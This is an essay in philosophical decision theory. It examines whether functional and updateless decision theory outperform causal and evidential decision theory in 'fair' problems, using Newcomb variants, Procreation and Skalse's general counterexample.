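A formula shows where CDT and UDT part company. Suppose an agent makes one choice, and the rules refer only to that act once she has performed it. Write P(*o*) for the chance that she observes *o*, and v(*o*, *a*) for her expected payoff if she then does *a*. Then

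u(π) = Σ P(*o*) × v(*o*, π(*o*))

Since P(*o*) does not depend on her policy, she maximises the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately, which is what CDT recommends. The formula fails in the transparent problem because the chance of seeing a full box depends on her policy. It also fails in counterfactual mugging, where the chance of each observation is always one half but her payoff after heads depends on the act her policy assigns to tails.

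### Choices that nobody gets to make

Suppose Ann and Beth both play the transparent game, find box B empty, and take the $1,000. If box B had held the million, Ann would have left the $1,000 behind and Beth would have taken it too. Their actual behaviour was the same, but before the predictor filled box B or left it empty, Ann's expected winnings were $990,010 and Beth's were $11,000.

If we count only what people actually do, the game was unfair, because it treated Ann and Beth very differently though they behaved alike. If we also count what they would have done with a full box, they did not behave alike, and the game was fair. The transparent problem is therefore fair only if we count what people would do in a situation that may never arise, and that arises 1% of the time for someone like Beth.

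Read literally, the 2010 condition excludes the problem, because it allows the rules to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have applied the condition so strictly, since he argues in the same work that one should leave the $1,000. He may have thought of "how many boxes to take" as a single decision that everyone faces, whose answer can depend on what they see. On that reading, a decision is already a policy, and the later wording only makes this explicit.

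One early reader of that work argued on other grounds that the transparent problem isn't decision-determined, citing an agent who copies the predictor by taking only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. The simpler filling rule doesn't determine whether the predictor should fill the box for this agent. Drescher replied that the objection doesn't apply to his own rule, and the reader agreed that this rule seemed to make the problem decision-determined.

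The same-policy test suggests that the simpler rule is incomplete rather than unfair, because it leaves u undefined for the policy of copying the predictor. If the predictor broke the tie by tossing a coin, u would have a value and the problem would be fair, but it would be unfair if she checked which decision theory the agent follows.

Counting conduct that never occurs has a familiar parallel in lending. Before a bank lends to you, it considers whether you would repay, which you can't do unless it lends to you. A causal theorist can accept this and still deny that it makes comparing Ann's and Beth's winnings fair, because the rival standard of equal opportunity requires them to have the same chance of finding a full box.

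### Why nobody can beat the best policy

The definition has a simple consequence:

1. In a fair problem, an agent's expected payoff is u(π), where π is her policy.
2. Suppose one agent knows u and adopts a policy π\* that maximises it, so that u(π\*) ≥ u(π) for every available policy π.
3. Any rival has some available policy, π′, and expects u(π′).
4. Since u(π′) ≤ u(π\*), no rival has a higher expected payoff.

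Yudkowsky described such an agent in 2010 and called her Gloria. The argument assumes that Gloria and her rivals want the same things, that they can adopt the same policies without penalty, and that one of those policies is at least as good as all the others. It also assumes that u stays the same whoever is playing, which is harder to guarantee when the problem contains a copy of one of the players.

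Gloria's advantage is an average over everything she might observe, so she can still do worse than a rival on a particular occasion. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the blackmailer and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs an average of $900, because the victim usually never hears from her, while a policy of paying always costs $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, and loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment.

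If she is one of the unlucky nine, she refuses after receiving the letter and loses $1,000,000, when paying would have cost her $1,000. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that nobody's policy costs less on average than hers, before she knows which case she is in. If the blackmailer made this mistake with more than 1 in every 1,000 refusers, paying would cost less on average, and Gloria and the follower of FDT would both pay.

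FDT doesn't appear in the proof. Anyone who adopts π\* does as well as Gloria, including a follower of CDT who committed to it early enough and someone who one-boxes because she hates carrying things. To turn the proof into a theorem about FDT, we would have to show that FDT always selects π\*. When a problem specifies how the forecast varies with the agent's policy, a version of FDT that ranks policies will select it. But without a general account of how FDT handles impossible suppositions, the claim about FDT is still supported only by examples.

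### A result or a restatement

The proof is short because the definition already contains most of the result. If payoffs depend only on policies, nobody can beat the agent with the best policy. CDT has its own theorem for problems whose rules refer only to acts already performed. One could even write a theorem for the alphabetical rule, whose followers are unbeatable in problems where the alphabetically first option has the highest payoff. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* complained in 2026 that every theory has its own version of expected utility, so each is "best" according to itself.

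The alphabetical class is rigged, though, because it contains just the problems that the alphabetical rule gets right. The classes for CDT and for policies select problems by what their rules may refer to, and leave open which act will be rewarded.

Every problem in CDT's class is also in the policy class, because payoffs that depend only on acts already performed also depend only on policies. Gloria does as well as a follower of CDT in all of these problems. In the remaining fair problems she does at least as well, and in some, such as Newcomb's, she does far better. It is hard to see how anyone could widen the policy class much further, since no theory can do best in every problem once predictors may respond to the theory itself. The proof therefore shows that a single agent can be unbeatable across this whole range of problems, but it doesn't settle whether being unbeatable in this sense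 is what makes a choice rational.

Schwarz objects to the phrase "depends on" in Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. If it means evidential dependence, he says, followers of EDT will often outperform followers of FDT. If it means subjunctive dependence, which concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently, a follower of CDT will agree that this kind matters. But she will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which followers of FDT do better in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks it is peculiar and tailored to FDT.

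The same-policy test meets part of this objection because it doesn't require any special view about dependence. The test is whether people with the same policy face the same distribution of payoffs, and followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can all check that they do in Newcomb's problem.

However, D(*x*) is the distribution an agent faces *before* the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty. If we instead compare agents after that point, with the same money in front of them, Newcomb's problem still treats like behaviour alike, but two-boxers do better. The requirement to treat like behaviour alike doesn't determine which starting point to use. Schwarz's objection to the wording has an answer, but his suspicion that the standard was chosen to suit the theory still applies to this choice of starting point.

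In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill writes that claiming FDT does best in fair problems is "a pretty weak argument" if one can't define those problems or explain why they are interesting. He adds that citing FDT's success in the classic cases begs the question, because a follower of CDT thinks two-boxing has more expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

The complaint about definition is the easiest to answer. Demski replies that UDT's optimality is straightforward in "single-player extensive form games". Such a game can be drawn as a tree of chance events and one agent's choices, with marks showing which points she can't tell apart. A policy assigns an act to each state of knowledge she might be in, and the tree determines the policy's expected payoff. Demski concedes that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic and mathematics, the difficult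 cases FDT was meant to handle.

MacAskill had also objected to scoring choices by the agent's original probabilities. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but after tasting both kinds you find that you prefer hummus. By your original probabilities, avocado looks better, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that even by your original probabilities, the policy of choosing whichever you turn out to like beats always choosing avocado. This is correct. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, UDT doesn't tell you to ignore what you learn. In ordinary cases it gives the same advice as updating on the evidence, and it differs only where your policy affects what you observe or what you get in situations you are not in.

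The charge of begging the question is harder to answer. A follower of CDT can agree that the function u assigns $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing, but deny that u measures how good a choice is. In 2010, Yudkowsky claimed only that one could construct Gloria and that a follower of CDT who expected to face such problems would want to become like her. He said he had not shown that she was rational.

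A one-boxer can't use the regret of CDT's followers to show that policy-based problems are the right ones for judging a theory. A predictor who pays people according to their decision theory can make anyone want to switch theories, so Yudkowsky holds that wanting to switch counts against a theory only if the problem that creates the desire is fair. The one-boxer must therefore already assume that policy-based problems are fair tests before she can use this regret to criticise CDT by its own standard.

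Yudkowsky explains why this class of problems is interesting. He considers an objector who says that the purpose of a decision is to bring about good effects, so a predictor who rewards decisions in any other way is like someone who pays you for believing that the sky is green. He replies with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which even a purely selfish driver will rescue you if she expects you to pay her more than the trip costs. She has no wish to reward irrationality and doesn't care how you reason. We will meet problems of this kind whenever we deal with people who can partly foresee our behaviour.

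This is the best reason to care about policy-based problems, but real cases rarely meet the definition exactly. Yudkowsky admits that some people may blush more readily than others, or sincerely believe that they will pay when they won't. A driver who reads faces will then treat two people differently even if they have the same policy. Yudkowsky's definition of Gloria doesn't cover such a case. People also care about motives, and may treat a friend who helps out of affection differently from one who helps out of calculation, even if both would always do the same things.

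An example from MacAskill suggests that the class of fair problems is even smaller. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. On MacAskill's reading, FDT recommends two-boxing against her, because she hasn't modelled the agent's reasoning. One-boxers can answer that she would treat a Scot and an Englishwoman with the same policy differently. That would make the game unfair, so FDT's failure to win it wouldn't count against the theory. But MacAskill thinks that the vast majority of ways to predict people are like this. If he is right, someone who one-boxes in those cases can't appeal to the theorem.

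A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, suggests a more modest use of the idea. It treats the advice to leave the $1,000 or pay the driver as something like cooperating with your past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. On this view, you can use u to judge which commitments are worth having and keeping, and a two-boxer can accept the proof without giving up CDT. A reader replied that this gives up the word "rational" too soon, because no one has yet ruled out a more elegant theory under which we wouldn't have to force our future selves to be irrational.

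## Cases that test the definition of fairness

The same-policy test gives clear answers when a predictor pays people for what they do with her boxes or for the theory they follow. Critics of FDT have looked for problems that are harder to classify. In some, the predictor pays you for what you would do in a different problem. In others, the rules name a particular theory, but two people who act alike get the same money whatever theories they follow.

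### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz asks whether you should commit yourself to one-boxing before you know whether you will ever meet Newcomb's predictor. The usual argument for doing so is that the commitment earns you more in Newcomb's problem and makes no difference elsewhere. Schwarz responds with Newcomb's Revenge, a case that Bentham's Bulldog later used against FDT. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she detected that you would two-box in Newcomb's *original* problem.

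Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including followers of FDT. A reader asked whether FDT followers would commit to taking one box in the original problem and both in the Revenge. Schwarz agreed that they would, and said that this is why they get $1,000 while committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor fills the box for people who would one-box in the original. If the predictors read everyone correctly, the payoffs are:

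| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Newcomb's Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would one-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Would two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schwarz sees no reason to call the Revenge less fair than the original, since Newcomb's predictor also favours people with a particular disposition, the opposite of the one the demon favours.

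According to the post, a follower of FDT who understands the whole set-up loses nothing, so the demon must be deceiving someone. She has to simulate the player and let the simulated player believe that the problem is the original one. The post argues that no theory can do better than the others once such deception is allowed, because every Revenge has a corresponding Apology.

This reply works only if the demon uses simulations. Schwarz says only that the demon has tried to detect what you would do, which she could do by reading an essay in which you explain why you would take one box. Nobody in this version has a false belief. You know exactly how the Revenge works, and you were sincere when you wrote the essay.

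So one-boxers have to exclude the Revenge on the ground that it pays for behaviour outside the dilemma. The reason is the same as for the predictor who pays people for their theory. A one-boxer would not have become rich whatever she did with the demon's boxes, so her poverty is not evidence of how well she handles them.

The transparent problem makes it harder to say what counts as part of a dilemma. One-boxers count what Beth would have done with a full box as part of her dilemma, though she never saw one. They then need a reason not to count a player's choice in Newcomb's problem as part of the Revenge.

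They can answer that, before the predictor acted, seeing a full box was a possible outcome for her in the game. But the Revenge can easily be set up so that the same is true of it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you play Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, you know this in advance, and the predictor is always right. A policy now covers both games, and people with the same policy have the same prospects, so the combined game is fair. Over the combined game, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem earns an average of $500,500, and two-boxing in it earns $501,000. The best policy is to two-box in both games, and a follower of UDT would adopt it.

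Schwarz is right that paying people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem is not inherently unfair. But if the payment is part of the same game, people who follow policy-based theories take it into account when they choose a policy, and they lose nothing. They lose only when we describe the Revenge as a separate problem and judge them there by a policy they adopted for something else.

A comment on the defence of FDT shows why it is tempting to keep problems separate. In its example, a small Newcomb's problem has boxes of $1 and $1,000, and a large Revenge has boxes of $1 million and $1 billion. The demon in the Revenge looks at what you would do in the small game. If you might be in either game, you should two-box in the small one, even if the chance that you are in the Revenge is only about one in a million.

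That is a good reason to draw a boundary somewhere, but it doesn't determine where. The restriction to the dilemma at hand is principled once someone has specified which situations the player might face. The phrase "the dilemma at hand" doesn't specify them, and how often anyone meets a demon like Schwarz's is a separate question.

### A predictor who simulates somebody else

A problem from 2012 targets timeless decision theory (TDT), the predecessor of FDT, without paying players for what they do in another game. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's original problem. Before you came in, the predictor simulated a follower of TDT facing this problem. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated player took only that box, and left it empty if she took both. The predictor does this for every player, whatever theory they follow.

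A follower of TDT reasons as she would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated player uses her procedure, so if that procedure outputs two-boxing, box B is empty. She therefore one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT or EDT works out that the simulated player one-boxed, so box B is full. Her choice is no evidence about a procedure she doesn't use, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

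The gap is small here, but the predictor can widen it by putting more in box A. If box A held $999,000, the others would leave with almost twice as much as the follower of TDT.

The predictor treats followers of TDT the same as everyone else, even though she seems to discriminate against them. Anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, including a follower of TDT who does so by a mistake that the simulated player didn't make. Anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000. The problem therefore passes the same-policy test and even the stricter test that admits only acts already performed.

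The game also satisfies the two-boxer's standard. All the players have the same money in front of them, so they have equal opportunities in Wells's sense. If we make box B transparent and have the predictor show the simulated player a full box, every real player sees a million dollars in it. Followers of TDT take only the million, while the other players also take the $1,000. The argument from riches therefore counts against a one-boxing theory in a game that both sides should call fair.

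The same thing happens to FDT if the predictor simulates an FDT agent instead. This looks like a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they could construct. FDT doesn't select the best policy here, which is to take both boxes. Gloria would take both, so the case doesn't refute the proof about her.

One possible reply for defenders of TDT is to imagine a theory, TDT-prime, that differs from TDT in some trivial detail. If the predictor doesn't recognise followers of TDT-prime as followers of TDT, they can apparently take both boxes and win, which suggests that the problem penalises a label. But the player's reasoning is what matters, not the label. If a follower of TDT-prime reasons in a way equivalent to TDT, she should see that her choice and the simulated player's will match, and she should one-box too. If her reasoning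 differs enough to break that connection, she gets $1,001,000 by the same rule as everyone else.

Another reply is that the predictor has arbitrarily singled out TDT. Suppose, then, that she treats the two theories exactly alike by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or a follower of TDT. If the coin lands heads, the simulated follower of CDT takes both boxes, so box B is empty for every visitor. If it lands tails, the simulated follower of TDT takes only box B, so box B is full for every visitor. A visitor who follows TDT takes only box B and averages $500,000, while a visitor who follows CDT takes both boxes and averages $501,000.

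It also wouldn't help followers of TDT to behave like followers of CDT, because Box B would then be empty after tails as well, and everybody would leave with $1,000. Followers of TDT still lose out, but their loss is easier to excuse because it results from CDT's lack of restraint, while followers of CDT profit from the restraint that TDT recommends.

A more technical worry is that the set-up may not make sense. If the predictor tells the truth to everyone, she must also tell the simulated player that she has already run a simulation, which would require another simulation, and so on without end. She can avoid this by telling each player that either she has run the simulation or the player is the simulation. The simulated player doesn't need to learn her own choice in advance, so a computer could run the set-up in finite time.

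### A recipe for defeating any theory

These examples are only a weak objection to CDT, because when the predictor simulates a CDT agent, every agent gets $1,000 and none does better than a CDT agent. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a method for constructing a counterexample to any decision theory, including CDT.

Take any decision theory and call it XDT. A transparent box holds $1,000, and you may take either that box or an opaque one, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 if XDT doesn't. You know all this. Skalse calls the problem DP(XDT), and assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. That leaves three possibilities:

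1. XDT permits only the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
2. XDT permits only the opaque box. Its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
3. XDT permits either box. The opaque box is then empty, so a theory that insists on the transparent one does at least as well, and better than any follower of XDT who takes the opaque one.

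Whoever fills the box only has to work out what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone can follow it. She doesn't need to predict anybody, and she doesn't check the player's beliefs. If XDT's advice depends on prior beliefs, she picks one set of beliefs in advance and fills the box according to what XDT recommends given those beliefs.

DP(XDT) easily passes the same-policy test. It also rules out the defence of CDT that two-boxers give in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, Joyce could say that Irene, who refuses the $1,000, had better options than Rachel. But Skalse points out that in DP(XDT) the boxes hold the same money for every player, and each act has the same consequences whoever performs it.

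No theory can recommend the best-paid option in every fair problem. If XDT is the rule that tells its followers to take whichever box holds more, it is impossible to follow. If it permits taking the opaque box, that box is empty, so it should forbid taking it. If it forbids taking the opaque box, that box holds $2,000, so it should require taking it. Somebody does best in each of Skalse's problems, as the proof about Gloria requires, but it can't always be a follower of the same theory.

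Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories don't face the same problem in DP(XDT). Their situations are physically alike, since the same acts lead to the same results, and they have seen the same things. But if they know which theory they follow, they assign different probabilities to the opaque box's contents given each choice. If two people face the same problem only when they share all their beliefs, DP(XDT) doesn't show that one theory outperforms another.

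Skalse notes that this would also rule out comparing players in Newcomb's problem who know their own decision theories. Weatherson found the same drawback in Ahmed's reply to Wells.

The alternative is to say that followers of XDT are right to take the transparent box even though others earn more, because they would get nothing if XDT recommended the opaque box. This seems reasonable, but the people who take the $2,000 don't seem to be making a mistake either, so the right choice would depend on which theory you already follow. Skalse doubts that this position differs from saying that the players face different problems.

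### The agent who can simulate the predictor

The predictor in these problems usually knows more than the player, but in Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor, the player has more computing power and can work out what the predictor forecast. She reasons that the forecast is already settled, that she can calculate it, and that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever it is. The predictor can't simulate her in full, but it can tell that she will reason this way, so it leaves box B empty. A player who couldn't calculate the forecast might have taken only box B and found $1,000,000 in it.

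*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the LessWrong contributor orthonormal, makes this precise with players who act on mathematical proofs. The player searches for a proof that one of her acts earns $1,001,000, then for a proof that one earns $1,000,000, and so on down. She performs the first act for which she finds such a proof. The predictor searches for a proof of what she will do. It fills box B if it proves that she will one-box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

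The post uses two sets of axioms. Peano arithmetic covers the whole numbers, and the set theory ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

| | Player | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player trusts the predictor | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Peano arithmetic, no limit on length | She one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| The player simulates the predictor | Peano arithmetic, no limit on length | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | She two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

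In the top row, the player can prove that the predictor's proofs are sound and that the predictor can trace her limited search to the end. So she can prove that she will one-box if and only if the predictor proves that she will, and from this she derives that one-boxing earns a million. If ZFC is consistent, she finds no proof of anything better.

In the bottom row, it is the predictor's search that ends after a fixed number of steps, so the player can trace all of it and learn what is in box B. She then proves that two-boxing gets her whatever is there plus $1,000, and she takes both boxes. The predictor's stronger axioms let it prove in advance that she will do this, so it leaves box B empty.

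A comment on the post points out that Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent. This player therefore can't prove that the predictor is reliable, so perhaps she is right to take both boxes. She still doesn't get the million, but the example becomes a less clear case of a clever agent outsmarting herself.

The problem in the bottom row is unfair by the same-policy test. One player might be programmed simply to take one box, while another takes one box after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. They act alike, but the predictor fills the box only for the first. A player's payoff therefore depends on how she reasons, even when her reasoning doesn't change her actions.

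Yet this has little to do with why the player who simulates the predictor doesn't get the million. The predictor understood her and correctly predicted that she would two-box. If she had been the sort of player who obviously takes one box, she would have got the million. The test excludes the problem because of how the problem treats other players.

In a repeated version, the predictor forecasts a player's choice from her record in many earlier rounds. This removes the unfairness, because players with the same record get the same forecast, however they reasoned. A player who always calculates the forecast and takes both boxes will keep finding box B empty, so she still loses in a version that the test counts as fair.

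One-boxers also can't dismiss the problem as a curiosity about proofs, because it closely resembles ordinary bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A human and a follower of UDT who can simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human writes 9, trusting that his opponent will foresee it, and she writes 1. Like the rock with "$9" painted on it, he gains because his opponent can easily predict his choice but can't change it.

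### Procreation

In 2018, Schwarz described a case in which you are deciding whether to have children and know that having them would make your life miserable. You follow FDT, and you have reason to believe that your father did too when he faced exactly the same choice. You would rather live miserably than never have existed.

A follower of FDT considers what would be true if FDT recommended against having children. Her father would probably have had none, so she probably wouldn't exist. She therefore has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT observes that she already exists, so she has no children and is happy.

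In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn objects that the case punishes people simply for following FDT, and offers a mirror image in which the father followed CDT. In that version, Heighn argues, followers of FDT live happily and followers of CDT don't exist. Heighn also proposes a version meant to be fair, Procreation*, in which your father followed whatever theory you follow.

Some invented numbers help here. Let a happy life be worth 100, a miserable one 50 and never existing 0, and suppose that fathers do what their theory recommends 90% of the time. A follower of FDT whose father also followed it compares 0.9 × 50 = 45 for having children with 0.1 × 100 = 10 for having none. The averages, counting people who never come to exist, are:

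| | Child follows FDT | Child follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father followed FDT (Procreation) | 45 | 90 |
| Father followed CDT (Heighn's mirror image) | 10 | 10 |
| Father followed the child's theory (Procreation*) | 45 | 10 |

The mirror-image case doesn't show what Heighn wants it to show. If both fathers followed CDT, the children are equally unlikely to exist, and any who do exist will have no children and be happy. A child therefore gains nothing by following FDT, just as no one does better than a follower of CDT when the predictor simulates a follower of CDT.

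Heighn's view of which version is fair also conflicts with the same-policy test. In Schwarz's original, a follower of FDT who remained childless by mistake would do as well as a follower of CDT, because her father's choice doesn't depend on her. People who act alike have the same prospects, so the case is fair. In Procreation*, a follower of CDT who would have children by mistake probably doesn't exist, since her father followed CDT correctly, while a follower of FDT with the same policy probably does. This version is therefore unfair, because people with the same policy fare differently depending on their theory. To make it fair, we would have to specify that the father shares the child's *policy*, which would make it much like Newcomb's problem.

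In 2022, a reader made a related complaint to Schwarz, arguing that followers of CDT and FDT don't face the same problem because being childless leads to a good life for followers of CDT and to no life at all for followers of FDT. The outcomes look that way when a follower of FDT imagines her theory giving different advice. But if she did remain childless, she would still exist and would be happy.

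The blogger omnizoid makes this point in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra* with a similar case, in which only people disposed to cut off their own legs are likely to exist. He says that once you exist, nothing you do can change that. A commenter replied that this assumes you can't be a simulation that someone is using to decide whether to create you. This reply might help in omnizoid's case, but Procreation involves no simulation, only a father who thought about the same question long ago.

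The more serious objection is that Procreation is inconsistent. A reader argued in January 2019 that if your father was certain to choose as you do, your not having children would imply that you don't exist, even though you do. The case also leads to a regress, because your father had children, though it made him less happy, only because his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on back. Some first ancestor had no such reason and would have remained childless, so none of his descendants could exist. Another reader added in 2022 that, as the case is described, only your existence depends on a father's choice, so your father didn't have the same reason to have children and can't have faced the same decision.

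Schwarz replied that he never meant the connection to be certain. In his case, you only have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice, and there is a significant probability that you wouldn't exist if FDT had advised against having children. Followers of CDT and EDT can analyse that situation without contradiction, and he could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it.

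This resolves the contradiction, because a chain of believers can start with one ancestor who had children for some other reason, and his descendants can reasonably, if wrongly, suspect that he reasoned as they do. It also agrees with the top row of the table, where the child who follows CDT is just as likely to exist and is happier. But what FDT recommends is still somewhat unclear, because it depends on how closely your father's decision was tied to the output of the procedure you are now using, and a vague belief that he "followed FDT" doesn't settle that. Schwarz, who regards FDT as only a sketch of a theory, asked its defenders to show him the proper calculation.

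### Naming a theory while paying by conduct

It is easy to assume that a problem is unfair if its rules mention a decision theory. The cases show that this is a mistake:

| | Do the rules name a theory? | Same prospects for everyone who acts alike? | Who does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Revenge | No | Only if conduct in Newcomb's problem counts | People who would two-box there |
| Simulated follower of TDT | Yes | Yes | Followers of CDT and EDT |
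| DP(XDT), where XDT permits one box | Yes | Yes | People who take the other box |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | No | No | Players who can be seen to be one-boxers |
| Procreation | Yes | Yes | Followers of CDT |

Behaviour-based fairness forbids the alphabetical predictor from using your theory to decide what to pay you. It allows the other predictor to simulate a follower of TDT when deciding what to put in a box that anyone can open. So one-boxers can't say both that behaviour-based fairness is the right definition and that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

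Tightening the definition of fairness to exclude problems in which somebody else runs the player's decision theory would exclude too much, including Newcomb's problem itself. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) one-box in that problem precisely because they think the predictor has modelled their decision procedure.

A more careful repair would require each policy's payoff to be the same no matter who considers adopting it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition by FDT's calculation, since anyone who imagines two-boxing should expect about $11,000. The problem with the simulated follower of TDT fails it, because a follower of TDT who imagines two-boxing expects $1,000, while other people who two-box get $1,001,000.

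This gives one-boxers the verdicts they want, but only if we let the contents of the box vary when a player imagines her own theory giving different advice. A follower of CDT holds the contents fixed, so she concludes that the follower of TDT would also get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and therefore that the problem is fair and TDT gives bad advice in it.

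## Scoring theories over many problems

A test of fairness excludes some problems, and the behaviour-based test still admits some that followers of FDT lose. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also suggests a method that excludes none. Each problem gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A theory's score is the sum of what its followers earn in each problem multiplied by that problem's weight. The theory with the higher score is preferred.

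### Weights in place of a ban

The post compares FDT and CDT on five problems, including Newcomb's Revenge, which rewards people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and Newcomb's Apology, which rewards people who would one-box in it.

| Problem | Weight | How much more a follower of FDT earns |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | *n* | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | *r* | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | *a* | $1,000,000 |
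| Predictor pays only followers of CDT | *c* | −$1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays only followers of FDT | *f* | $1,000,000 |

FDT's overall lead is therefore

$999,000 × *n* + $1,000,000 × (*a* − *r*) + $1,000,000 × (*f* − *c*)

If the Revenge has the same weight as the Apology, and the two predictors who pay by theory have the same weight as each other, the last two terms are zero. FDT is then ahead by $999,000 × *n*, however small *n* is, and this result doesn't require calling any problem unfair.

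The problems in each pair get equal weight because they differ only in whom the predictor favours. If you don't know which predictor you are more likely to meet, you have no reason to give either problem more weight. The post compares this to the "no-free-lunch" theorems in computer science, according to which no method beats any other when you average over every possible problem. It advises anyone who runs into such a theorem to get a prior, meaning a view about which problems are likely.

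Equal weights express ignorance, so evidence can make them unequal, and a small difference can change which theory scores higher. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 1%, it gives FDT a lead of $9,990. CDT overtakes FDT if the Revenge's weight exceeds the Apology's by one percentage point.

The argument also depends on which problems we pair. Schwarz treats the Revenge as the counterpart of Newcomb's problem, and if the two have equal weight, they almost cancel, leaving two-boxers $1,000 ahead. One-boxers can reasonably answer, as a commenter on the post hints, that the true reverse of Newcomb's problem is a game in which the predictor fills box B for people she expects to take both boxes in that game. A follower of FDT would take both boxes there and earn as much as anyone, so Newcomb's problem has no opposite that cancels it.

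Other pairs of games don't cancel either, and some favor CDT. Suppose a predictor decides whether to fill everybody's box by simulating a follower of FDT. FDT's followers then get $1,000 less than CDT's. If the predictor simulates a follower of CDT instead, everybody gets the same amount, so CDT scores higher when the two games have equal weight.

### Newcomb's problem against its Revenge

Suppose that predictors never make mistakes, that a share *q* of the problems people face are Newcomb's, and that the rest are Newcomb's Revenge. The average earnings are:

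- Disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = $1,000 + *q* × $999,000
- Disposed to two-box in it: *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000

One-boxing is ahead if $1,999,000 × *q* is more than $1,000,000, which means that *q* must exceed 1,000/1,999, or about 0.5003.

How often each problem occurs matters only in combination with the stakes. If the demon in the Revenge paid $10,000,000, one-boxing would earn more overall only if more than about 91% of the problems were Newcomb's.

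Schwarz considers neither problem more far-fetched than the other and asks, "Who knows which you are more likely to face?" He concludes that without more information about the world, we can't say which disposition would earn you more. We can't derive weights for the problems from ignorance alone, because equal weights give different answers depending on which problems we list. If we give each of the two problems a weight of one half, two-boxers come out ahead by $500. If we add the Apology and give each of the three problems a weight of one third, one-boxers average about $667,000 and two-boxers about $334,000, though we know no more about the world than before.

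An agent who knew the weights could use them to choose how to act. A follower of UDT, for instance, would one-box in Newcomb's problem only if *q* was above the threshold. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that anyone knows the weights. The commenter writes that people will hardly ever meet such problems, and that artificial agents might meet them but have no good reason to assume that their priors over problems are accurate.

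### Greene's success-first view

Greene also judges theories by their results, but his method is closer to a drug trial than to a sum over every conceivable problem. Just as a pharmacist varies the treatment and observes what happens to the disease, a decision theorist can vary the theory that people follow and work out from the description of a problem how much they would earn on average. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it is justified by this kind of test.

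The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, neither option is better, so the players pick at random and win half the time. Real players mostly say heads and win much more often. Schelling thought the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

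The result of a trial depends on what we vary. If we vary only the act, and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, taking the $1,000 always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the theory and let the predictor respond to it, people whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. Greene measures success by varying the theory, starting from the moment when the agent could have adopted it. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, he says, the trial no longer tests the agent's theory, because nothing the agent adopted could have influenced the forecast. Greene differs here from defenders of FDT, who would still one-box if the forecast came from an accurate model of their reasoning.

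Greene puts three conditions on a proper trial. The agents' beliefs must match the real chances, the agents must have unlimited capacity to think, and the rewards must make no essential reference to the theory an agent uses. He compares a demon who kills followers of CDT to someone who poisons every patient given the real treatment in a flu trial. So he keeps the ban on rewards tied to a named theory and doesn't need them to cancel out.

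EDT does well in Greene's trial of the original Newcomb's problem, but its followers end up as poor as CDT's when both boxes are transparent. Greene concludes that their getting rich in the original doesn't vindicate EDT. He wants a theory whose followers get rich in both versions and also do well in other problems, which he takes to include smoking in the lesion case.

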